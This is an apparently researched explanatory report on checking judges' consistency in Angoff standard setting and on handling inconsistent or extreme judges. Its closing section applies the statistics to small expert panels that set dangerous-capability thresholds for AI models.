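Checks on intrajudge consistency test for such contradictions. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* that evidence from outside the exercise is difficult to collect, so arguments for a cut score rely heavily on showing that the judgements are internally consistent. DeMauro and Powers (1993), in *Logical Consistency of the Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, treat logical consistency as a minimum requirement that nearly everyone could accept.

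### The Rasch model

To recognise a contradiction, an analyst has to know how an examinee's chances on one item relate to their chances on another. The simplest model of this is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. As Planinic, Boone and colleagues (2019) explain, it has two parameters, the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

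probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are both on the theta scale, in units called logits.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

*Locating objects on a latent trait using Rasch analysis of experts judgments* explains that the gap is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each extra logit therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

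An item characteristic curve is an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of answering an item correctly rises with ability. In the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape, and a harder item's curve is further to the right. The curves never cross, so if one item is harder than another for one examinee, it is harder for all of them.

The two-parameter model lets some curves be steeper than others, so they can cross. The three-parameter model also gives each curve a floor above zero, because even a very weak examinee can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In all three models, software estimates the items' parameters from real examinees' right and wrong answers.

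### Van der Linden's consistency index

Wim van der Linden, a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, turned this into a check on judges. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies*, proposed estimating how far a judge's ratings are from any consistent set of probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to examinees' answers, and set aside any items that do not fit it.
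2. Add up the judge's ratings, and find the ability at which an examinee's expected score equals that total.
3. Use the model to calculate the chance that an examinee of this ability has on each item.
4. Take the difference between each rating and the matching chance, ignore the plus and minus signs, and average the differences over the items. The result is called E.

The differences are the judge's misplacement of the item probabilities. Van der Linden's own term is "errors of specification".

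E is then converted into the consistency index C:

C = (M − E) / M

M is the largest possible average error for those item probabilities, calculated by averaging the worst possible error on each item. If the model gives a probability of 0.90 for an item, the worst rating is 0, an error of 0.90. If it gives 0.30, the worst rating is 1, an error of 0.70. A judge with no errors has a C of 1, and a judge who made the worst error on every item would have a C of 0.

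For example, suppose five items have difficulties from −2 to 2. A judge rates them 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, which adds up to 2.75. An examinee with an ability of about 0.29 would have the same expected score.

| Item difficulty | Rating | Chance at ability 0.29 | Misplacement | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.21 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.78 |
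| 0 | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.25 | 0.85 |

Ignoring the signs, the misplacements average 0.17, which is E. The last column averages 0.76, which is M. C is therefore about 0.78.

The judge put the items in the right order but used too little of the scale. The ratings run from 0.40 to 0.70, while the model's chances run from 0.15 to 0.91. Judges often overrate hard items and underrate easy ones like this, which is one cause of a low C.

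The positive and negative misplacements cancel out because step 2 picks the ability that makes the totals match, so the judge's cut on these five items is 55% with or without them. They affect the cut when the items change. If the test had only the three easiest items, the judge's ratings would imply that a borderline examinee has an ability of −0.45 and would score 42% on the full test. With only the three hardest items, the implied ability would be 0.92, which corresponds to 65% on the full test.

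Because the totals are matched, C also compares judges with their own idea of the borderline examinee. Harrison (2013), in *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure*, describes the goal as ratings that fit each judge's individual conception. If two judges rated perfectly on this test, one picturing an examinee with an ability of 2 and the other an ability of −1, they would set cuts of 81% and 33%. Both would have a C of 1, although at least one of the cuts must be unsuitable for any given purpose.

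### Why a C of 0.78 may not be good

A C of 0.78 is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1, because a judge can score well above 0 without reading the items. Suppose a second judge does this and rates all five at 0.55. The total is again 2.75, so the ability and the model's chances are the same as before. E is 0.25, and C is 0.67.

A third judge has the order of difficulty exactly backwards, and rates the easiest item 0.40 and the hardest 0.70.

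| Judge | Ratings, easiest item first | C | Correlation with the model's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.55 for every item | 0.67 | None |
| Third | 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.57 | −0.97 |

Even the backwards judge gets a C above half the maximum, because M is the error of someone who rates the hardest items 1 and the easiest 0. Nearly all real judges are far from this extreme, so their values of C fall in the upper part of the scale.

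C can also miss mistakes in the order of the items. If the first judge swapped the ratings of the two easiest items, C would not change, because both ratings would still be too low, and by the same total amount.

It is more useful to compare the judges with the second judge, who gives every item the same rating. The first judge's E is 0.17 and the second's is 0.25, so the first judge's knowledge of the items removed about a third of the error. The same calculation gives minus one third for the third judge, so something is clearly wrong with that judge's ratings.

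Each test and each judge needs a separate baseline, because the baseline depends on how much the items vary and how high the cut is. *The Use of Rasch Modeling To Improve Standard Setting* (MacCann and Stanley, 2006) provides data for a very high cut. Six teachers rated a 50-item mathematics test from the New South Wales School Certificate, imagining students who only just belonged in the top performance band. For 30 of the items, the article lists the panel's average ratings and the Rasch model's chances of a correct answer. On these items the averages have a C of 0.93, but a rating of 0.88 for every item would have a C of 0.87. Students this strong are likely to get almost every item right, so a judge who gives only high ratings can't be far from the model's chances.

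C has no accepted cutoff below which a judge counts as inconsistent, and no standard formula shows how much it would vary by chance. An analyst can partly make up for this by shuffling a judge's ratings among the items at random. Shuffling doesn't change the total, so the ability, the model's chances and M stay the same. In the five-item example, C averages 0.66 over all 120 possible orders, and only four of them reach 0.78, so the first judge did better than chance. On a longer test, a computer could try several thousand random orders.

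This test only shows whether the judge knew anything about which items were hard. With a hundred items, a judge with only slight knowledge could pass, so an organiser would still have to decide how much misplacement is acceptable.

### Results from real judges

*Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique* (van der Linden, 1982) used answers from 156 pupils to a 25-item physics test. Only 18 of the items fitted the Rasch model satisfactorily. Eight judges rated the items using the Angoff method and nine using the Nedelsky method. Van der Linden found serious errors in the ratings, and they were considerably larger with the Nedelsky method. This is not surprising, because Nedelsky judges have only a few possible ratings and so can't avoid some misplacement.

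Tavakol and colleagues calculated C for eight clinical academics at the University of Nottingham. The academics rated two 90-item tests, which 358 final-year medical students had taken, and the researchers used the three-parameter model to allow for guessing. C ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 on the first test (average 0.78) and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the second (average 0.79). The researchers describe these values as relatively high and conclude that the judges rated consistently.

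The same judge was the least consistent on both tests, which suggests that C reflects something lasting about a judge. But Judge 8, the most consistent on the first test, tied for sixth on the second.

The article gives no baseline. It does list 20 items from each test with the ratings of the most and least consistent judges, along with the model's chances, which is enough to calculate one. (For the first test, the text names Judge 4 as the least consistent, while the heading above the ratings has Judge 2.)

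| Judge | C on all 90 items | C on the 20 listed items | C if the judge had given all 20 the same average rating | Correlation with the model's chances on the 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, most consistent | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Test 1, least consistent | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Test 2, most consistent | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Test 2, least consistent | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

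In three of the four rows, the judge would have had a higher C by giving the same rating 20 times. The "most consistent" judge on the first test did no better than chance on these items, because randomly shuffling that judge's ratings would give an average C of 0.78, slightly above the actual 0.77.

These 20 items may not be typical. Over all 90 items of the first test, the panel's average ratings correlated 0.83 with the model's probabilities, so the panel presumably did much better on the other 70. A C of about 0.8 is not enough to show that the judges were consistent, though they may well have been. The most consistent judges on the two tests differ in C by only 0.07 on the listed items, although one judge's ratings were clearly related to difficulty and the other's were unrelated to it.

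The table also suggests that 20 items are too few for ranking judges. On the first test, the judge who was least consistent overall had the higher C on the listed items.

Tavakol and colleagues call their average error of 0.14 "not serious" and note that it is smaller than van der Linden's. The two studies used different models and tests, so the smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that the Nottingham academics were better judges. Tavakol and colleagues also repeat van der Linden's warning that exams with different item difficulties may give different results.

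### When the model is wrong

C counts any difference between a judge's rating and the model's predicted chance of a correct answer as the judge's error. If the model is wrong about an item, a judge who is right about it gets a lower C.

Guessing is a good example. In the five-item test, the Rasch model gives the borderline examinee a 15% chance on the hardest item. If that were a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who knew nothing would have a 25% chance. Suppose all five curves had a floor of 25% and the same difficulties. The matching ability would be −0.59, and the examinee's chance on the hardest item would be 30%, much closer to the judge's rating of 0.40. C would rise from 0.78 to 0.85, although the judge's ratings hadn't changed.

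A more complex model does not fully solve the problem, because it has more parameters to estimate from the same answers. MacCann and Stanley also argue that van der Linden's second step is incompatible with models other than Rasch. In those models, examinees with the same total score can have different abilities, depending on which items they got right. This complicates estimating an examinee's ability, but a judge's total is an expected score, which still rises steadily with ability in the three-parameter model. Each total therefore matches exactly one ability, unless it is so low that an examinee could expect to reach it by guessing alone. Tavakol and colleagues used this relationship, so their approach seems sound on this point.

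The check also cannot use items that fit no model. Van der Linden had to leave out seven of 25, and Tavakol and colleagues say that analysts must exclude any misfitting items, although they found none. The judge's ratings of these items still count towards the cut score, so the check covers only some of the ratings that determine it. The excluded items may also be the ones that judges find hardest to rate, for instance because the wording is ambiguous.

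The number of examinees also limits the precision of the check. With 156 pupils, the estimated chance of success on an item of medium difficulty has a standard error of about four percentage points. Even a perfect judge would therefore have an E of about 0.03, or nearly 0.05 with a class of 73, as in the Emirates. MacCann and Stanley sampled 10,000 students, which makes this error negligible.

Finally, a judge may depart from the model on purpose. One who believes that every safe doctor must know the answer to a hard question might rate it 0.95, even if many borderline students get it wrong. That judge is rating what examinees should know, while the model predicts how they would perform. An organiser who wants to use the index should therefore tell judges clearly to predict performance.

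### Finding the ratings that cause the trouble

C is a single number for each judge, so finding the ratings that are out of line requires looking at the individual misplacements. In the New South Wales data, most of the listed differences between the teachers' average rating and the model's chance were below 0.10. But for item 16, one of the hardest on the test, the teachers' average was 0.90 and the model's chance was 0.55. Only 17% of all students answered that item correctly.

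MacCann and Stanley also show how to convert each rating into the ability it implies, by turning the Rasch formula around:

ability = difficulty + ln(rating / (1 − rating))

A perfectly consistent judge's ratings would imply the same ability on every item. The first judge's ratings in the five-item example imply abilities of −1.15, −0.59, 0.20, 1.00 and 1.59, so this judge seems to have pictured a stronger borderline examinee for each harder item.

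Judges may find logits hard to interpret, so MacCann and Stanley convert each implied ability into a cut score for the whole test, which a teacher can easily understand. The panel's ratings of the 50 items implied cuts from 37 to 49 out of 50, with the middle half between about 40.5 and 45.5. The rating for item 16 implied a cut of 49.

But this method exaggerates small differences near the ends of the scale. The teachers rated item 10 at 0.99, trivially different from the model's probability of 0.95, yet the rating implies a cut of 48.6, almost as extreme as item 16's. A rating of 1.00 would imply an infinite ability. Van der Linden's method avoids this problem because it compares probabilities directly.

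### Checks that do not need a fitted model

The correlation between a judge's ratings and the items' observed difficulty is easier to calculate than C because it requires examinees' results but not a Rasch analysis. The analyst can use the percentage of all examinees who answered each item correctly, or the percentage among only those who scored close to the cut. The second group better matches the examinees the judges were asked about, but it may be tiny. The Emirates class had roughly six students within two points of the pass mark, and a percentage from six people has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

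Correlation is sensitive to different mistakes than C. It would identify the backwards judge, whose correlation is −0.97, but not the first judge, who used too little of the scale and still has a nearly perfect correlation of 0.97. Reporting the correlation, the standard deviation of the judge's ratings, and C with its baseline would cover both kinds of mistake.

A new test has no examinee results, so a judge can be compared only with the rest of the panel. The simplest check is to correlate each judge's ratings with the average of the other judges' ratings. In the made-up panel of three judges rating four items, Judges A and B each have a correlation of 0.58 with the others, while Judge C has −0.18. Judge B's stringency does not affect this check.

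Judge C also stands out in the remainders from the analysis of variance. The squared remainders sum to 300 for Judge A, 300 for Judge B and 1,200 for Judge C, so Judge C accounts for two thirds of the judge-by-item variation. With so few judges, Judge C's high rating of item 4 also inflated the other judges' remainders, because it raised the item's average and made Judges A and B look too low on it.

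Many-facet Rasch measurement is a more elaborate version of this comparison. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes it as a family of models that add variables to the usual two, examinees and items. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* gives a version for graded performances that subtracts both the judge's severity and the item's difficulty from the examinee's ability. For Angoff ratings, the model can leave out the examinees and predict each rating from the judge's stringency and the panel's view of the item's difficulty.

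The analyst then compares the predicted ratings with the actual ones and calculates a fit statistic for each judge. A value near 1 means that the judge's ratings vary around the predictions about as much as they should under the model. A much higher value suggests erratic ratings, while a much lower one means that the ratings are unusually predictable, which can happen when a judge uses only a narrow part of the scale.

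George Engelhard and Gregory Stone adapted these methods to standard setting in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings Obtained from Standard-Setting Judges* (1998). They analysed nine judges' ratings of 213 multiple-choice items from a certification exam for nurses. The judges differed significantly on which items were essential for certification. In this analysis, an item's position on the scale shows how essential the panel thinks it is, which may have little to do with how many nurses would answer it correctly.

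| Check | Requires examinee results? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| C | Yes, and a model that fits them | Looks high even for uninformed ratings |
| Ability implied by each rating | Yes, and a model that fits them | Exaggerates differences near 0 and 1 |
| Correlation with observed difficulty | Yes | Misses ratings that use too little of the scale |
| Correlation with the rest of the panel | No | Misses errors the judges share |
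| Many-facet Rasch fit | No | Misses errors the judges share |

The weakness of the last two checks can be serious. On the 20 listed items from the first Nottingham test, the two judges' ratings correlated 0.78 with each other, but only 0.01 and 0.12 with the model's chances. Comparing the judges only with each other would have suggested that both understood the items well.

The two judges rated item 14 of that test at 0.80 and 0.75. Under the model, the borderline examinees implied by the judges' totals had chances of only 0.31 and 0.36 of answering it correctly. A colleague who correctly rated the item at about 0.35 would have looked like the inconsistent one. Without examinee results, an unusual rating is therefore a reason to ask the judge about the item, but not evidence that the judge is wrong.

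## Deciding what to do with inconsistent or extreme judges

A judge may stand out because the judge's own ratings contradict each other or because the resulting cut score is unusually high or low. Contradictory ratings may be a measurement problem, but an extreme cut score may reflect a legitimate view of who counts as borderline, and the purpose of a panel is to collect such views.

### Telling strict judges from inconsistent ones

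The data in *Reconciling Experts' Differences in Setting Cut Scores for Pass-Fail Decisions* (Longford, 1996) include both inconsistent and extreme judges. The 16 experts each read 17 pieces of writing and passed or failed the writers, rather than using the Angoff method. *A Standard Setting Exercise* (Linacre, 1996) reprints their decisions.

Linacre kept the most lenient judge, Expert 6, when he calculated the pass mark, but left out the strictest, Expert 13. Expert 6 passed 16 of the 17 writers and failed only Writer 3, whom nearly everybody failed, so this expert had a low standard but applied it sensibly. Expert 13 passed only six. This expert failed Writer 10, who had the highest mark in the sample, and was the only one to pass Writer 3, who had one of the lowest.

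The case against Expert 13 depends heavily on the decision about Writer 3. Expert 13's decisions have no correlation with the number of other experts who passed each writer, but the correlation is about 0.35 when Writer 3 is left out. Expert 13 may have ticked the wrong box for that writer. An organiser who can still reach a judge should ask about a decision like this before dropping the judge.

A similar check for Angoff ratings is to correlate each judge's ratings with the rest of the panel's. Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) illustrated a version of this in *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method* and thought it might be useful when some judges' expertise is in doubt. Tavakol and colleagues report that Clauser, Clauser and Hambleton (2014) instead correlated each judge's ratings with the chances of success estimated from examinees'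 results. Neither correlation is lower just because a judge is strict.

These correlations are unreliable on short tests. Suppose a judge's ratings would correlate 0.5 with the rest of the panel's over a very long test. On ten items, the correlation would be negative about 7% of the time. In a panel of ten such judges, the chance that at least one would seem to have the order of difficulty backwards is roughly even. With 120 items, a negative correlation would almost never occur.

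### Feedback and another round of ratings

The mildest response is to show judges which of their ratings look out of line and let them rate again. In the made-up panel of three, Judge C was more lenient than Judge A on the first three items but rated item 4 at 0.85. If Judge C had misread that item and changed the rating to 0.25, the panel's cut would fall from 65% to 60%. Excluding Judge C would raise it to 67.5%, so excluding a judge can move the cut in the opposite direction from correcting the judge's mistake.

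The best evidence on feedback comes from a randomised experiment, *Non‐numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure* (Harrison, 2015), in which 36 judges rated a test in three rounds. Between rounds, half received feedback on the consistency of their ratings of individual items, and the other half did a different task. The feedback contained no numbers, so judges had no target to copy. Judges who received it improved their consistency significantly more than the others, especially after the first round. They also came to disagree less about individual items, while the other group's cut scores became more variable.

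In Harrison's dissertation, the judges had all taught at secondary level or above, and the test had 50 vocabulary items. Between the first and third rounds, the share of unexplained variance fell from 36% to 23%, but the standard error of the cut score fell only from 1.49 to 1.38. According to Harrison, feedback helped as much as hiring two more judges would have. This fits the change in the standard error, since (1.49 / 1.38)² is 1.17, which would make ten judges as precise as about 12.

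The gain is small because disagreements about individual items mostly cancel out in the cut score. Consistency feedback mainly improves the item ratings, which matter more when a programme plans to reuse the items or equate later forms.

Discussion puts more pressure on judges, because they see what their colleagues think. In *Interjudge Consensus and Intrajudge Consistency*, Friedman and Ho (1990) asked whether judges on a panel can agree with each other and also be individually consistent. Eleven judges from different regions of the United States rated 65 items from a national health certification exam. They then received a list of everyone's ratings and discussed it. All of them changed at least four ratings, and two changed 20 or more. The techniques meant to increase consensus also made individual judges more consistent.

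This is plausible, because a panel's average often follows item difficulty better than one judge's ratings do, so moving towards the average usually helps. But the summary of the study doesn't mention a group that rated the items again without the discussion, and a second look may have helped by itself. The discussion also meant that the judges' final ratings were no longer independent, so the usual formula would understate the error in their cut score.

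Judges can also be given feedback on how examinees performed on each item. Such feedback can make ratings more consistent even if the judges merely copy the data, so researchers have tested judges with false data. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, included some incorrect data in their experiment. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, inverted the data. If 10% of minimally qualified candidates would be expected to answer an item correctly, the judges read that 90% would.

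Peabody's judges worked online without discussion and had to answer each item themselves. Those who answered an item correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty over the data. That protects a panel from false data, but a judge who is confident but wrong may also disregard accurate data.

### Medians and trimmed means

An organiser can also leave the ratings alone and combine them in a way that gives extreme judges less influence. The median is the middle cut, or the average of the two middle cuts if the number of judges is even. A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of judges at each end. The ten faculty cuts that Kassab and colleagues report, in order, were:

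59.23, 63.11, 63.96, 64.90, 66.58, 67.83, 68.62, 77.17, 78.71, 81.21

The mean is 69.1%, the median is 67.2%, and the mean without the highest and lowest judge is 68.9%.

The trimmed mean and the median both protect well against gross errors, and they don't require anyone to decide that a particular judge is wrong. If someone had typed Judge 1's cut as 18.21 instead of 81.21, the mean would have fallen by 6.3 points, the trimmed mean by 2.4 and the median by 1.5.

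The median works less well when a panel is split. The seventh and eighth faculty cuts are more than eight points apart. Replacing the three most lenient judges with three whose cuts were 78% would raise the mean by 4.8 points but the median by 10.4, because the middle of the panel would move across that gap.

"The median" can also mean two different numbers. In the made-up panel, the median of the judges' cuts is 60%, but adding up the median rating of each item gives 63.75%. An organiser who plans to use a median should say which one.

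### Weighting judges and adjusting their ratings

Weighting gives some judges more influence than others:

weighted cut = Σ(w × judge's cut) / Σw

Here w is a judge's weight, and Σ means adding up over all the judges. Unequal weights make a panel less precise if all the judges' cuts vary equally. The effective panel size is the number of equally weighted judges that would give the same precision:

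effective panel size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the Emirates school gave its three strictest judges half weight, the cut would be 67.4%. The weights would add up to 8.5 and their squares to 7.75, so the effective panel size would be 8.5² / 7.75, or 9.3. This calculation is valid only if the school chose the weights without looking at the cuts. Giving judges less weight because they are far from the average partly excludes them.

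Weighting judges by their consistency makes little difference on a long test. If two judges are equally likely to be strict or lenient, but the variance of their remainders is 600 squared points for one and 60 for the other, averaging over 120 items reduces those variances to 5 and 0.5. Variance in stringency adds 52.64 to each, giving totals of 57.64 and 53.14. The best weights are inversely proportional to these totals, so the less consistent judge should still get 92% of the other's weight.

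Weighting judges by the consistency index C would change even less. The eight Nottingham judges had values of C from 0.74 to 0.81 on their first test. Using these as weights would give an effective panel size of 7.99.

With only ten items, weighting could help because the erratic judge should have about half the other's weight. But ten items are too few to identify erratic judges reliably. The estimated variances of two equally consistent judges would still differ by a factor of two or more about one time in three. Weighting ten equally consistent judges by the inverse of those estimates would typically reduce the panel's effective size to seven or eight, and the judges who lost influence would do so by chance.

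Other methods adjust the ratings. Maurer and colleagues tested a way of calibrating judges' accuracy against archived test results and found it potentially useful. But an estimate of a judge's average error from ten archived items would be uncertain by about 4.6 points, given disagreements like those of the Emirates faculty. More importantly, archived results can show that a judge is wrong about how hard an item is, but not that the judge has the wrong borderline examinee in mind, so adjusting for a judge's overall stringency would remove a legitimate opinion along with any mistake.

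It may be safer to adjust only the ratings of items that a judge does not know. Verheggen and colleagues suggest a statistical correction for items the judge answered incorrectly, but want other researchers to replicate their study first. In their data, judges gave lower ratings to items they did not know. Peabody and Wind (2019), in *Exploring the Influence of Judge Proficiency on Standard‐Setting Judgments*, used many-facet Rasch measurement for a similar adjustment, but found that judges who got easy items wrong tended to see them as easier. A correction based on one exam could therefore make the ratings on another worse.

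Longford kept the experts' differences and modeled them using logistic regression with random effects. This method treats the experts as a sample from a wider population and includes their disagreement in the standard error of the cut score. His two examples showed that taking these differences into account is essential. For Angoff ratings, the usual error formula includes this disagreement as judge variance.

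### What happens when a school drops its strictest judges

Excluding judges is the most intrusive option, and it can produce misleading results. The faculty cut scores show how this could happen if the school noticed the gap in the list and dropped the three judges above it.

| How the school combines the cuts | Cut (%) | Standard error calculated from the judges kept | Real standard error of the rule |
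|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 69.1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Median | 67.2 | | 2.74 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 68.9 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Mean without the three highest | 64.9 | 1.21 | 2.49 |

The last column shows how much the cut would vary if the school kept drawing new panels of ten and treating them the same way. This assumes that judges' cuts follow a normal distribution with the spread seen in the Emirates.

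Dropping the three strictest judges would make the cut score slightly less stable across repeated panels than the plain mean, and about 3.4 points too low on average, even if there was nothing wrong with any of the judges. The standard error seems to fall from 2.33 to 1.21 because the seven who remain agree better once the school has removed the ones who disagreed.

The 95% interval calculated from the seven remaining judges is 61.9% to 67.9%, which excludes the full panel's cut of 69.1%. Ricker associates a low standard error with better agreement and less uncertainty about the cut. Here the judges agree more only because of how they were selected, and the uncertainty is no smaller.

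Of the 120 ways to leave out three of the ten judges, dropping the three strictest gives both the lowest cut score and the smallest standard error. Dropping the three most lenient instead would give a cut score of 72.1%. A school that chose which judges to drop after seeing the ratings could therefore move its pass mark by up to seven points and justify the change as quality control. At roughly 1.4 students per point, dropping the three strictest judges would let about six more students pass.

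The published data give no good reason to single out the three strict judges. Judges 9 and 10 used a narrow part of the scale, but so did Judges 6 and 8, whose cuts were among the lowest. If the three belong to a group of teachers with higher expectations, dropping them would hide a real disagreement within the faculty.

A common rule excludes any judge more than two standard deviations from the mean. It would keep all ten judges, because even Judge 1 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The rule can't exclude anyone from a very small panel, because an extreme judge also increases the standard deviation. With n judges, nobody can be further from the mean than (n − 1) / √n standard deviations, which is 1.79 for five judges.

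### Should organisers screen judges at all?

Maurer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for screening judges. They could confidently tell experts from non-experts and estimate the right answers for the items. The experts' ratings were both more accurate and more reliable. An organiser has good reason to keep out people who don't know the subject, especially from a small panel, where one such person can have a large effect. But this evidence supports choosing judges carefully at the start more than removing them after they have rated the items.

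Removing judges because they disagree is much harder to defend. In the simulated panels of Shulruf and colleagues, agreement among judges explained only 5.1% of the variation in how far the cut score fell from the true one. A weak relationship is expected because, in samples from a normal distribution, the spread is independent of how far the average is from the true value.

Panels that mixed experts and non-experts also did better in the simulation than panels of only one kind. This can be reconciled with the real experts' greater accuracy because Shulruf and colleagues assumed that experts are stricter than novices. A panel of only experts would therefore tend to set the cut too high in the simulation, even though each expert's ratings were less erratic. The result is a reason to include both strict and lenient judges, but not to recruit people who don't understand the test.

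Judge 6 in the study by Verheggen and colleagues is a harder case. This registrar was very lenient, and the researchers kept the ratings as an example of how diverse judges can be.

Without Judge 6, the panel's average stringency would have been 58.2% on the first set instead of 55.7%, and 56.4% on the second instead of 53.7%. The article gives the overall average without Judge 6 as 47.7%, but this must be an error, since removing the lowest value cannot lower an average. The standard error on the first set would have dropped from 3.2 to 2.2 points, which could tempt an organiser to exclude the judge.

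Keeping Judge 6 was reasonable. The judge was even more lenient six months later, so the low ratings were not a passing mistake. However, the judge could have misunderstood the instructions in the same way both times, and a conversation with the judge about the borderline student would have been better evidence than either set of ratings.

The case for keeping strict and lenient judges is stronger than the case for removing them. Excluding a judge is justified when the judge lacks the agreed qualifications, has a conflict of interest, did not finish the task, or still gives ratings unrelated to item difficulty after feedback. With judges like the Emirates faculty, going from ten to nine raises the standard error by only 5%, but the greater danger is that exclusions will move the cut score.

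### Rules to fix before anyone sees the ratings

The education researcher Gene Glass wrote in 1978 that setting standards was "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined", as NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) recounts. Choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the cuts would prove him right. Before the first rating, an organiser should write down:

- the qualifications judges must have, and the reasons for which the organiser may exclude someone
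- the consistency check, its threshold and the smallest number of items on which it may be used
- the feedback judges will receive, and how many chances they will have to rate again
- whether the cut will be a mean, a median or a trimmed mean, and how many judges the organiser will trim
- who decides on exclusions, and how many exclusions would make it necessary to convene a new panel

The people who decide whether to exclude a judge should not know how the exclusion would affect the cut score. An analyst can arrange this by subtracting each judge's average from all of that judge's ratings before passing them on. The deciders can then see how each judge's ratings vary across items, but not how strict each judge was.

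The 1999 professional standards, quoted in NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), call for a full description of how an organiser selected the experts and collected their ratings. That description should include any exclusions and the reasons for them. The organiser should also publish the cut, its standard error, the number of judges and the number of examinees who pass, both before and after the exclusions. The organiser should also report each judge's own cut, including those of excluded judges, and the ratings made before any feedback or discussion.

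If the Emirates school had dropped its three strictest judges, a report of both cut scores would show 69.1% with them and 64.9% without them. Readers could then ask why dropping three judges changed the results of about six students.

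## What a small panel setting an AI capability threshold would need

An AI threshold panel is a group of experts who decide what test performance would show that an AI model has reached a capability of concern, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. No published study appears to have used the Angoff method for this. Developers and researchers do ask experts, often fewer than ten, for related judgements, but they seldom work out how much the answer would change with a different group.

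### How experts take part now

Developers usually describe their thresholds in words. Each company in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating the thresholds "can be challenging". One developer's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is met when a model gives non-experts "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that developer at 25% for quantitative thresholds because the framework doesn't define how much uplift is material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) criticizes the word "meaningfully" for the same reason. These phrases serve as descriptions of the borderline examinee, but nobody has turned them into a test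 score.

For the September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate how useful it was. The scale ran from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it 0.

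If the chemists' ratings were 3, 3 and 0, the mean would be 2 and the standard error 1. With only three judges, the 95% interval would cover the whole scale. Anthropic plots each expert's rating but gives no interval. The experts also rated scenarios they had produced themselves, so either a strict expert or a poor scenario could explain a low rating.

Anthropic bases some of its cuts on experts' test scores rather than their judgements. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the cut is 0.221, the average score of the experts who took it. Anthropic gives 95% intervals for the models' scores on this test but treats the cut as exact. Three recent models scored between 0.55 and 0.59, so even a large error in the cut would not change the result. On one of two longer virology tasks, however, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a cut of 0.80.

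The final decision can rest with one person. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides what the results mean for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. By the time the officer decides, the experts' separate opinions have become one document, and nobody can calculate from it how often another group would have reached the opposite conclusion.

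The closest thing to an Angoff panel is a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking puzzles from the Cybench test, ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest a language model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25%.

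The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven gave estimates for every puzzle. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. These are the final estimates of the other five, who worked in two groups:

| Puzzle (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
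| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF (330 minutes) | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. The experts disagreed mainly about how to interpret the test, and a longer test of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement.

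Suppose a regulator wanted developers to act once the estimated chance passed 40%. Group A's average passes 40% at the 42-minute puzzle, while Group B's never passes it, even at the hardest puzzle. Averaging all five experts puts the threshold at the 244-minute puzzle, which neither group would have chosen.

Murray and his co-authors published their confidence intervals and the raw estimates, so readers can check the intervals. For the hardest puzzle, the five estimates average 58%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 81%.

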